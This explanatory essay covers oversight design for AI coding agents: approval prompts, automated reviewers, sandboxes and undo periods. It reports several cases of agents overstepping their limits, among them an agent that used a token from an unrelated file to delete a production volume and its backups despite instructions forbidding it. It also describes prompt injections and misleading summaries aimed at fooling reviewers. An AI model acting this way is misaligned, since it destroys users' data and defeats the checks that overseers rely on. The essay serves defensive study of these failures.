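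The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, it ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. This required a token, a kind of password for programs, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent one request to Railway, and nine seconds later the volume and the backups stored in it were gone.

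The agent's written instructions placed the action in the forbidden tier, since they ruled out destructive commands unless the user asked for them. But no program enforced those instructions, and the agent acted alone, at level 7 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Nobody at PocketOS approved the deletion, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. A permission prompt might have helped, depending on what the user looked for. The request contained the word "volumeDelete" and an alphanumeric ID for the volume, but nothing showing that the volume held live data. Someone who believed the agent was working only in staging could have read the whole request and approved it. But even without knowing what the volume contained, they could have noticed that they had never asked for anything to be deleted.

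Customers had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but a deletion requested directly by a program took effect immediately. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to programs' requests too.

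The two accounts disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full permissions. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Either way, Crane did not know what the token could do, and the agent's actual permissions came partly from a file that nobody thought of as a permission setting.

Crane also emphasizes the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation fits the events, but the agent gave it afterwards in answer to a question, so it is not a record of what led to the deletion.

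### Incidents under other rules

Anthropic describes an incident among its own staff that the automated reviewer stopped. During a long session, an agent tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of programs running on a shared cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The reviewer flagged the commands before they ran, without a person having to spot the danger first.

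The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. It therefore could not directly observe what those programs were doing, but it could still compare the commands with the user's request. The same comparison might have stopped the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic's list of actions the reviewer should block includes a very similar case, in which an agent gets a login error and starts searching for other credentials.

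This comparison is less reliable when the user's request is vague. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The shop owner's request to clean up the customer database is also vague, and an agent or a reviewer could read it as permission to delete almost anything.

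A ban can fail if it is only an instruction. *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, a post by Prisma, which sells database tools, cites the 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent wiped a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The deletion was forbidden, but evidently nothing blocked the command.

In other cases, the agent was mistaken about what it was deleting. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 deleted a production database that it mistook for a test one. The agent had unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data. An approval prompt that read "reset the test database?" would have given the approver the same false information.

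Incidents also happen outside software companies. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor lost a year of lecture notes as well. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files in the project folder without consulting the automated reviewer, partly because programmers use version control, which keeps earlier versions of their files. Someone who keeps lecture notes in an ordinary folder may not have earlier versions.

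An agent can also do a lot of damage quickly. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that Claude Code deleted the files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the loss to links that make one folder appear inside another. An approval prompt that named only the link would not have shown where it led. A user who relied on interrupting the agent would have had less than two minutes to notice the problem, and only nine seconds in the PocketOS incident.

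## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

A permission prompt takes up someone's time whether or not it stops anything, so a company has to choose which actions are worth one. The choice depends on the chance that an action is harmful (p), the loss it would cause (L), the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches (r) and the cost of interrupting the reviewer (c). A prompt is worth showing when:

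p × L × r > c

The left side is the average loss that the prompt prevents.

### What a prompt is worth

Suppose one in 1,000 of the shop's database commands is harmful, and each harmful one costs $10,000. Suppose also that answering a prompt takes 30 seconds of someone whose time costs $100 an hour, so each answer costs $0.83. These figures are invented. Anthropic's paid testers actually stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

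The prompt breaks even at a catch rate of 8.3%. At 17%, it is worth $1.70, about twice its cost, but at 5% it is worth only $0.50, less than its cost. The same prompt about the same command is therefore worth showing early in a session but not late, when the catch rate is lower.

An unnecessary prompt can also make later prompts less valuable. Suppose the agent makes 50 routine requests, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the same loss, and then ten of the risky requests above. If only the risky requests raise prompts, those prompts prevent $17 of expected loss and cost $8.30 in time. If all 60 requests raise prompts, the catch rate has fallen to 5% by the time the risky ones arrive, and the prompts for those prevent only $5 of expected loss. The routine prompts cost $41.50 in time and prevent about $0.55 of expected loss, but they reduce the loss prevented by the later prompts by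 $12.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The testers who saw many prompts may have been careless from the start, and Yan's participants caught no more when a model cut their prompts from 18 to ten. Even so, the time needed to answer the 50 routine prompts is enough reason to rule them out.

The rule leaves out the cost of denying safe requests. If the user wrongly denies one safe request in 20, at $5 each in lost work, that adds an average of $0.25 per prompt. Nobody knows p or L precisely, but p × L varies so much between actions that rough estimates can sort most of them. Reading a product list and deleting the live customer database will fall into different tiers even if each estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

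The rule can also help decide how much a prompt should show. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the ledger raised the catch rate from 45% to 76% compared with a short description, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. At $100 an hour, the extra time costs $0.47. For the risky commands above, the extra catches are worth $3.08. For requests with a tenth of the expected loss, they are worth $0.31, so the short description is better. Half the requests in that experiment were forbidden, so the gain in ordinary use may be smaller.

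### Drug alerts and security warnings

Hospitals have long experience with prompts that appear too often. When a doctor orders two drugs that may interact, the prescribing software shows an alert, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 such alerts in 2020.

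Many of those overrides may have been sensible. In about 60% of them, doctors explained that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit, so a doctor who judged those alerts perfectly would dismiss about 91% of them. The two figures are not directly comparable because the patients were different. Still, a high override rate, like a high approval rate, doesn't prove inattention.

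Sorting alerts by severity is the usual remedy. Paterno and colleagues (2009) found that clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at a hospital that sorted its alerts and 34% at one that did not, according to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*. Experts quoted in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* consider sorting one of the most important ways to reduce overrides, though researchers disagree on how many levels to use.

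If the software did not let clinicians override the most severe alerts, the 100% rate shows that a forbidden tier works, not that sorting improved anyone's judgement. The two hospitals may also differ in many ways besides their alerts. The comparison supports separating the most severe cases from the rest, but it is weak evidence that people will judge those cases better once they are separated.

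Research on computer security suggests why the separation should be visible. Habituation means responding less to something as it is repeated. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* used brain scans to study habituation in people who saw the same warnings repeatedly. *When information security depends on font size* cites experiments in which habituation carried over to warnings that people had never seen but that looked like familiar notifications. A person could therefore give too little attention to a prompt to delete the shop's customer database, even the first time it appears, if it looks like the 50 harmless prompts before it.

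*Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time, as an effective way to combat habituation. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* reports experiments in which warnings made people slower to complete mobile payments, especially at medium risk. The delay suggests more thought, but changing a warning's appearance doesn't give a reviewer missing evidence, such as whether the invoices use the old table.

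### Where to put checks in a long task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use existing agents, and seven disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, people usually looked through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that step on.

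The model turns this routine into an expected time. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step i and will next check it after step j. Write V(j) for the shortest expected time to finish once step j is verified. Then:

Expected time = time to check + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [time to find and correct it + time to redo steps m to j + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. The program works backwards from the end of the task, choosing for each step the next check that gives the shortest expected time from there. The best schedule has more checks when the agent is less accurate or its steps take longer, and fewer when checking takes longer.

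For example, take a task of ten steps that last 20 seconds each. If step 2 is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo nine steps. An extra check after step 5 reduces that to four, saving 100 seconds. If step 9 is wrong, the agent redoes two steps either way, and the early check only shortens the search for the error.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people and simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Its checks reduced the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer. Thirty-nine participants preferred the extra checks.

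The average probably overstates the benefit. Every task in the comparison contained an error, but at the accuracy Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of tasks would have none, and checking those only adds time. The participants did not try evenly spaced checks, so the test shows that some checks are better than none, but not that this schedule is better than a simple one. The agent was working for 78% of the measured time, and someone who does other work during that time saves less from a shorter run and loses more from each interruption.

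The model's main safety problem is its assumption that a user who checks a wrong result will recognise it. In the first study, people failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials, and catch rates in the experiments on silent defects and permission prompts were far lower. The model also counts only time, so it treats every mistake as something the agent can redo. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions. Their schedule suits work such as merging records in a copy of the database, where a mistake wastes a few minutes.

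### Approving a plan

The earliest check comes before the agent has changed anything. In Claude Code's plan mode, the user can edit the agent's written plan before approving it. Anthropic's documentation lists three usual options: approve and let the automated reviewer check the work, approve but review each edit, or keep planning. If the user started the session with bypassPermissions available, the first option instead turns off nearly all further prompts. The user can therefore decide with one click both what the agent should do and how closely anyone will check it. A careful design would separate these decisions.

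The user can check a large share of the risk in a few minutes by reviewing a plan. Suppose the shop's clean-up takes 200 of the risky commands described earlier, with a total expected loss of $2,000. If the catch rate falls steadily from 17% to 5% over the first 50 prompts and stays there, the 200 prompts prevent $130 of the expected loss and cost $166. If a quarter of the risk is visible in the plan, and a user who reads it for three minutes catches half of that, the review prevents $250 of the expected loss and costs $5.

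The quarter and the half are guesses, but the plan would still be worth reading if it revealed a tenth as much. Users also appear to engage with plans, since they reject 39% of them, though often for reasons unrelated to safety. Zhou and colleagues say that early errors often come from badly communicated goals, and a plan can expose these errors before they spread.

A plan can't show what the agent has yet to discover or what mistakes it will make. "Delete unused test accounts" is a good plan even if the agent later picks the wrong accounts. Pilots in Olson and Sarter's study had the same difficulty when an acceptable instruction had effects they did not expect. Approving a plan is therefore a good way to check a task's goal and limits, but a deletion that can't be undone needs its own check once the agent knows exactly what it will delete.

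### Making mistakes cheaper

Approval prompts can catch harmful actions, but a company can also reduce the loss those actions cause. If it can restore a deleted table for $200 instead of losing $10,000, a prompt that catches 17% of harmful actions is worth about three cents, so the company can let the agent proceed without approval.

This is the reasoning behind tiers based on reversibility. AWS recommends writing the tiers as policies that a gateway enforces before the agent can act, so that they don't depend on the agent's memory.

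Whether an action is reversible depends on the system around it. In the PocketOS incident, classifying "delete volume" as reversible would have been correct for deletions made through Railway's dashboard but disastrously wrong for the deletion the agent made. A company should test that it can undo an action when it is taken by the route the agent will use.

The number of people and systems an action can affect also matters. By default, Claude Code's automated reviewer allows an agent to delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session, but blocks a command on a shared cluster that could also affect other people's jobs. Both commands delete jobs, so a rule based only on the word "delete" would either block too much or allow too much.

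Actions that look harmless individually can cause harm in combination, as in the example of the auditor and the raw invoice rows. To catch this, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files came from which data. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in their tests. When it could also block actions, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A company that sorts each action separately would miss many of these cases, even if it estimated well how reversible each action was.

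A sandbox limits what an agent can reach without anyone having to judge individual actions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex inside the company. The agent completed 9,280 of them within its sandbox, and the other 720 needed permission to cross the boundary. The sandbox removed about 93% of the possible approval prompts, and its protection did not decline as the session went on.

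Someone has to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and Anthropic points out that work needing the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox also can't prevent harm within the systems the agent needs for its job. It could stop the shop's agent from sending customer records to a stranger, but an agent that is allowed to clean up the live database can still delete the wrong customers. To guard against that, the shop needs a copy of the database for the agent to work on, or a login that can merge records but not drop tables.

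### How automated reviewers work

An automated reviewer can check the actions that remain, which are too numerous for a person and too varied for fixed rules. In Claude Code's auto mode, each tool call passes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's deny rules, ask rules and narrower allow rules. An ask rule brings up a prompt even in auto mode.
2. Calls that only read, and edits in the working folder, mostly go ahead. Exceptions include changes to protected files and the first attempt to read outside the folder.
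3. Nearly everything else goes to the automated reviewer.
4. If the reviewer blocks the call, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach.

Anthropic's configuration guide sets out the order in which the reviewer applies its rules. "Hard deny" rules come first, and neither the user's request nor any exception can override them. The built-in hard deny rule covers sending private data to outsiders. "Soft deny" rules cover destructive actions such as overwriting a project's shared history. An exception can allow these actions, and so can a specific request from the user, such as "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo".

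In the version Anthropic described in its engineering post, the reviewer worked in two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter leaned towards blocking and flagged 8.5% of harmless calls. A slower stage then reasoned about the flagged calls and reduced false alarms to 0.4%. But it also cleared some dangerous calls, which raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

That trade is harder to justify than the drop in false alarms suggests. With the invented values from earlier, the filter's extra catches are worth about $1.04 per call, so the second stage is worth having only if each false alarm it removes would have cost more than about $13. Anthropic expects a false alarm to usually lead to one retry. However, the filter alone would reach Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless calls, and users might turn it off. OpenAI makes the same argument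 for accepting fewer detections from its automated code reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms. A company running an agent unattended on valuable data has less reason to accept that exchange.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents the equivalent feature in Codex, which works differently. Codex works freely within its sandbox, and the reviewer considers only requests that would otherwise need the user's approval, mainly those to go beyond the sandbox.

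| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages, project instructions and most tool calls | The user's messages, relevant tool calls and their results, and the agent's visible messages |
| What the agent does after a block | Tries a safer approach | Finds a safer approach or asks the user |
| When automatic review stops | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, the user gets prompts again | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the turn |
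| How the user can overrule a block | By naming the action and what makes it dangerous, though some blocks remain | By approving one retry of the exact action, which the reviewer can still refuse |

The reviewers' inputs differ because each company accepts a different risk. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, and withholds tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. But a reviewer that can't read results may be unable to check whether the agent found a job's name in a list or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer can read the list and make its own read-only checks, but this exposes it to more misleading text.

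Both companies make it hard to override a block with a casual approval. This is sensible because, if every block led to an ordinary prompt, a person who approves most dangerous commands would undo much of the reviewer's work.

In the breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests it received. After the seven denials, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In manual mode, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

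### A reviewer without a guarantee

A statistical reviewer will sometimes make mistakes, and nobody can list them in advance. Anthropic's reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands in its test. If an agent makes ten dangerous attempts and each has an independent 11% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is about 69%. If the attempts come one after another, the limit of three blocks reduces that chance to about 30%.

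Attackers make the problem worse because they can look for actions that will be approved. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files with a particular tool before running the tests. The tool secretly sends the user's data elsewhere, but both the command and its stated purpose look ordinary. Trębacz and colleagues report that their own testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect that such systems will ever provide firm guarantees.

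Anthropic's best evidence against this objection comes from Trajectory Labs, which it hired to test 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with the reviewer and other safeguards switched off, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves. A reviewer's effect is easier to see in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since changed.

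All 72 attack attempts failed, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, and ten repeats of one attack are not ten independent tests. The attacks were also developed against an older Claude model, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to the current one. When Apollo Research attacked the reviewer more directly with synthetic cases, the reviewer missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

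A permission prompt offers no guarantee either, and Anthropic's testers missed far more than the reviewer did. Fixed rules are more dependable because Claude Code enforces them regardless of the model's output, but they cover only the cases their writer anticipated. An ask rule for commands that begin with "git push" does not match the same command with an option placed before "push". A reviewer that judges the effect of a command can catch variants that the rule misses.

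This reply justifies replacing routine prompts, but not relying on the reviewer where a single miss would be ruinous. Suppose an action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss. With a reviewer that catches 89% of such cases, the expected loss is still $11 per action. Anthropic's testers denied only about 5% of the commands that its reviewer allowed, so a prompt answered the same way would save about $0.57, less than it costs. A two-minute check that caught half the remaining danger would save $5.50 and cost about $3.30. If the agent doesn't need to be able to take the action, removing its access saves the full $11.

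### Matching the design to the action

For most actions, the evidence favours limiting what the agent can reach, keeping mistakes reversible and using an automated reviewer for what remains. Personal approval should go to a few actions with a large possible loss, and only when the person can see enough to judge them. In the shop's clean-up, that would give:

| Action | Suggested treatment | Reason |
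|---|---|---|
| Reading records and finding duplicates | Allow, with no route for sending data out | Mistakes cost little while the data stays inside |
| Merging records in a copy of the database | Allow, with a few checks along the way | The agent can redo the work |
| Running varied shell commands | Sandbox and automated reviewer | There are too many for a person to read carefully |
| Applying the finished merge to the live database | Personal approval, showing the rows changed in each table | It happens once, and the possible loss is large |
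| Removing the old table | Rename it, wait for a month's invoices, then ask | The delay can reveal a hidden dependency |
| Deleting backups or exporting the whole customer list | Forbid, by giving the agent no access | The task never requires it |

The evidence is weakest for the live merge, because no study described here measured how often people catch a dangerous request when they see only one or two a day, know the stakes are real and have the relevant facts. Until someone measures that, the shop should make and test a backup before the merge, even if a careful person will approve it.

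## Designing escalation, handover and practice

A company that removes most permission prompts still sends some decisions to a person. For example, Claude Code returns to manual approval after its automated reviewer has blocked three calls in a row or 20 in a session. The user, who may have spent two hours on other work, then has to judge the requests the reviewer blocked. These are probably the hardest decisions of the session, and the user is poorly prepared for them. This resembles an autopilot disconnecting, except that the agent waits for an answer.

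### After repeated blocks

The two limits point to different problems, so the user needs to know which one the session hit. If false alarms were independent and the reviewer still raised them on 0.4% of harmless calls, it would block all three of a given set of harmless calls about once in 16 million times. Three blocks in a row therefore nearly always mean a real danger or a recurring misunderstanding. Twenty false alarms would build up after about 5,000 harmless calls, which a very long session could reach.

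Even a single block changes the odds. Suppose, as before, that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and that missing a danger is 100 times as bad as stopping a safe request. A reviewer that catches 89% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe ones will block about 0.9 dangerous requests and four safe ones in every 1,000. About 18% of blocked requests are then dangerous, and the threshold for denying one falls from about 10 to:

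β = (0.82 / 0.18) × (1 / 100) ≈ 0.05

An ideal reviewer should therefore deny a blocked request unless the evidence points strongly towards safety. How much that person adds depends on the evidence they get:

| Evidence the person has | Dangerous blocked requests denied | Safe blocked requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (d′ = 1) | over 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Strong (d′ = 3) | 99.4% | 32% |

Asking a person is of little use when their evidence is weak, because they should then deny almost everything. If they have strong evidence, they can approve about two-thirds of the requests the reviewer wrongly blocked while letting very few dangerous ones through. This calculation combines error rates from different tests and assumes the person has evidence the reviewer lacked.

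Real people are unlikely to be this strict by default. The testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked. But they didn't know the reviewer's verdicts, so the study doesn't show whether a warning would have helped.

An escalation may work better if it asks the user to choose what to do next instead of asking for approval. Anthropic describes an incident among its own staff in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next. The user only had to choose where the report should go, not evaluate a command.

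Auto mode sets aside broad allow rules, and leaving the mode manually restores them. A company should also test whether repeated blocks restore them. If they do, the agent could continue without a prompt.

### What a handover should contain

Hossain and colleagues built their ledger on four principles: repeat the user's original restriction word for word, show the exact action, state its combined effect, and link every claim to evidence the person can open. A handover also needs the reason for the block and a safe default in case nobody answers. For the shop, it might look like this:

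| Part of the handover | Example |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | "Remove duplicates and test accounts. Leave anything the invoices use." |
| Reason for the block | The user did not name this table |
| Exact action | Delete the table "customers_old" from the live database |
| Combined effect | 41,000 records disappear, and an earlier step moved the only recent backup into the same storage |
| Evidence | The database's own log of programs that read the table, with a warning that it covers only 20 days |
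| If nobody answers | Keep the table and continue merging records in the copy |

The warning about the log matters because an invoice program that runs once a month may not appear in it. The sequence of earlier steps matters too, as it did for the captain of Air France 447, who returned to the cockpit without knowing what had led to the emergency.

Approval should also apply only to the action the person saw. Hossain and colleagues cite work by Wang showing that an agent can execute something different from what its user approved. If the shop owner approves a file of database commands and the agent then edits the file, the system should require new approval.

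Hossain and colleagues' monitor returns "unknown" when it can't determine whether an action breaks the user's restrictions. When the monitor worked from incomplete records and blocked every unknown, the agent finished only 76.7% of its harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknowns to a person and stating what evidence is missing.

That suggestion could bring back the original problem. In their audit, the monitor returned "unknown" for six of 120 forbidden actions and two of 120 acceptable ones. If those rates held when only one action in 1,000 was forbidden, a person would receive about 17 unknowns per 1,000 actions, and only about one in 330 of those unknowns would be a forbidden action. The counts are too small for a precise estimate, but a program should probably look for the missing evidence first and escalate only when the possible loss is large.

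A person may also need more choices than yes or no. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing the risks of agents, describe Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can return control so the user can change an action's details. The LangChain framework lets people approve, edit or reject each call. With an edit button, the shop owner could remove 20 doubtful accounts from a list of 212 without rejecting the whole deletion.

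Bengio and colleagues also report that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to write harmless-looking summaries to mislead reviewers. The facts in a handover should therefore come from the database and the record of tool calls, with the agent's explanation shown separately and labelled as such.

### How nuclear designers allow for slow operators

*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, states that a nuclear plant should need no human intervention for about 30 minutes after the start of an emergency that its safety systems are designed to handle. This gives people time to get ready to act. The safety systems should start automatically and have enough capacity, such as cooling water, to last through that period.

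The rule stops designers from relying on operators in the first 30 minutes after an event starts, though operators may act sooner. ONR acknowledges that the figure doesn't come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. It rests on the premise that errors are most likely immediately after an event starts, when operators are under stress and have many alarms to interpret. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example of a minimum for actions in the control room, and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

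An American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, varied the time with the rarity of the event. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, give the minutes from its 1994 edition:

| How often the event should occur | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes for one simple action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 4 | 14 |
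| Once in 100 to a million years | 20 | 6 | 26 |

Each further step adds a minute. Simulator measurements informed these times. Lee and colleagues, who work for a South Korean engineering company, argue that a flat 30 minutes is too conservative for common events. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), gives methods for calculating and validating the time limits.

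The method transfers to agents even though the minutes don't, since restoring a database is a different job from closing a valve. For every action an agent can take alone, a company should be able to explain what would happen if nobody responded for as long as people are normally away. For an agent that works from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. while its user sleeps, that means at least seven hours.

ONR counts the time from when operators learn of the problem, while the Western European regulators' association counts it from the event. Counting from the event is safer for agents, because a user may not learn of a mistake for weeks.

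The British rule also lets operators start a safety system early, but during the 30 minutes they should not be able to disable one that is responding correctly. At Three Mile Island, operators cut back the emergency cooling water that the reactor needed. For agents, this suggests that anyone on the team should be able to stop an agent at once, but that releasing a blocked action should take longer. Claude Code has a mild version of this, in which the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally to carry out an action blocked by a "hard deny" rule.

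ONR allows exceptions for simple cases. A crane driver can respond to an alarm in less than 30 minutes because the driver is already in control, the signal is clear and the right response is always to stop. Stopping an agent is nearly as simple if it is working on a copy of the database, but not if it is halfway through merging live records.

### Pauses, delays and undo periods

A company can give people time before an action, between the decision and its effect, or afterwards:

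| Method | Example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent waits for an answer before removing a table | The database keeps changing, or an attacker is still inside the system |
| Delayed execution | An email stays in a queue for 30 minutes | Nobody looks at the queue, or the message is urgent |
| Undo period | Deleted records stay in separate storage for 60 days | The data has left the company, or another program has already acted on the change |

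A delay is safer if the action is cancelled when nobody answers. Under management by exception, the action goes ahead unless someone objects, so the delay protects an overnight task only if someone can reverse the result in the morning. An email to a customer should therefore wait for a person's approval if sending it to the wrong recipient could cause serious harm, whereas an internal reminder can go out when the countdown ends.

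An undo period must last until the next event that would reveal the mistake, plus the time needed to diagnose and repair it. Suppose the agent deletes the old table on 2 March and the invoices fail on 31 March. If the staff take three days to find the cause and one to restore the table, they need 33 days. A 30-day undo period would expire while they were still investigating. A short undo period can also expire over a weekend. Railway now allows 48 hours to undo a deletion, so if the agent deleted something on Friday evening, the period would end on Sunday evening, before an office that closes for the weekend had reopened.

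The agent must also be unable to shorten the period or empty the storage. Otherwise one request could remove both the data and the backups, as happened at PocketOS. Restoring a whole database also erases every genuine order placed since the mistake, so the shop should test that it can restore one table without replacing the others.

An undo period cannot recall a customer list that the agent has posted publicly, and a payment may be recoverable only with the recipient's cooperation. These actions have to be guarded against beforehand, by removing the agent's access or requiring a careful decision.

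### Testing reviewers with planted requests

People who receive escalated requests may still lose concentration. To address the same problem, airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real bags, which tests screeners and gives them feedback. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' output in the same way, and giving people who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They do not report a trial of this.

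Two experiments with agents come close to testing whether feedback on planted errors helps people catch more of them. Anthropic showed each of its paid testers one planted command. This showed that a company can measure catch rates this way, but the testers had no further tests in which to improve. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment resolved more of the planted defects after seeing their results, but there was no comparison group without feedback.

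Planted tests have a cost that is easy to miss, because they make danger look more common than it is. Take the ideal reviewer with strong evidence from the earlier example, and suppose that this person treats missing a test as seriously as missing a real danger. For 100,000 real requests, of which 100 are dangerous:

| Planted tests | Real dangers caught | Safe requests stopped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
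| None | 77 | about 1,170 | about 3,500 |
| 1 request in 200 | 91 | about 4,750 | about 5,700 |
| 1 request in 50 | 96 | about 10,600 | about 11,000 |

The tests do more harm than good for someone who already reviews well. But with a tired reviewer who catches only 5% of dangers and approves everything else, the total cost is about 9,500. If one test in every 200 requests restored their attention, that cost would fall by about 40%. One test in every 50 would leave the company worse off than approving everything, which has a total cost of 10,000. Tests should therefore be rare, and missing one should not carry a penalty that pushes people to deny safe requests.

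The tests would also help a company judge its agents. Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, but an agent can look more reliable than it is if reviewers miss its dangerous requests. If reviewers find two dangerous requests in a month but catch only 20% of planted ones, the agent probably made about ten. This estimate holds only if the planted requests are as hard to recognise as the real ones.

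Judging individuals this way takes a long time. Someone who catches half of the planted requests has about a 5% chance of catching at least eight out of ten, so even ten planted requests give only a rough score. If one request in 200 is planted, a person who answers 200 a week would take ten weeks to see ten. Pooling results across a team is quicker and reduces the risk that a safety measure becomes workplace surveillance, which Mitchell and colleagues also raise.

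They also suggest signals that are easier to collect, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. These are weaker evidence than planted tests because reviewers may read faster as they gain experience.

### Rotation, manual practice and reasoning first

Moving reviewers between tasks is meant to prevent fatigue. Suppose a fresh reviewer would catch 17% of dangerous requests and a tired one 5%, the early and late rates in Anthropic's study. For 50 of the risky requests from the earlier example, each with an average loss of $10, replacing a tired reviewer would prevent about $60 in losses. A 15-minute handover costs $25 at $100 an hour, so rotation would be worthwhile. For requests with a hundredth of that risk, rotation would prevent only about 60 cents in losses, less than the handover costs.

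That calculation holds only if fatigue caused the whole drop, which the study didn't establish. The new reviewer also starts without knowing the state of the task. Rotation therefore suits requests that a person can judge from the handover alone, but works badly for a long database repair in which each decision depends on the last.

To preserve skills, Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration has similarly encouraged airlines since 2013 to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Casner's pilots struggled more with navigation and diagnosis than with hand flying, so copying that advice exactly would protect the wrong skill. The shop's staff should occasionally trace which programs use a table, or work out why a restored backup is incomplete, but they don't need to practise typing delete commands.

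The exercises also need to vary, because a single scenario, like the one the Air France pilots had practised, can leave out what makes a real failure confusing. A developer who repairs the same simulated failure every quarter may memorise the fix without learning how to diagnose other failures.

Another proposal is to make people think before they see the agent's recommendation. The shop owner might first enter how many accounts a deletion should remove and which ones it must not touch. If the owner expects about 50 and the agent has selected 212, the system can show the difference. This is better than asking "are you sure?" because a program can compare the owner's answer with the action.

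Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that designs that force people to think can reduce overreliance on AI advice. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may like such designs less. Neither finding covers what happens after hundreds of permission prompts, when typing a reason could become as automatic as clicking "approve". The closest result with agents is discouraging, since Yan's participants who wrote standing rules in advance approved more of the unrequested actions that reached them. However, a general rule about spending money is less specific than a prediction about one deletion, so writing rules and making predictions could have different effects.

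### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these design questions legal ones. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's high-risk category includes software that screens job applicants, but would not normally include a coding agent that tidies a shop's database.

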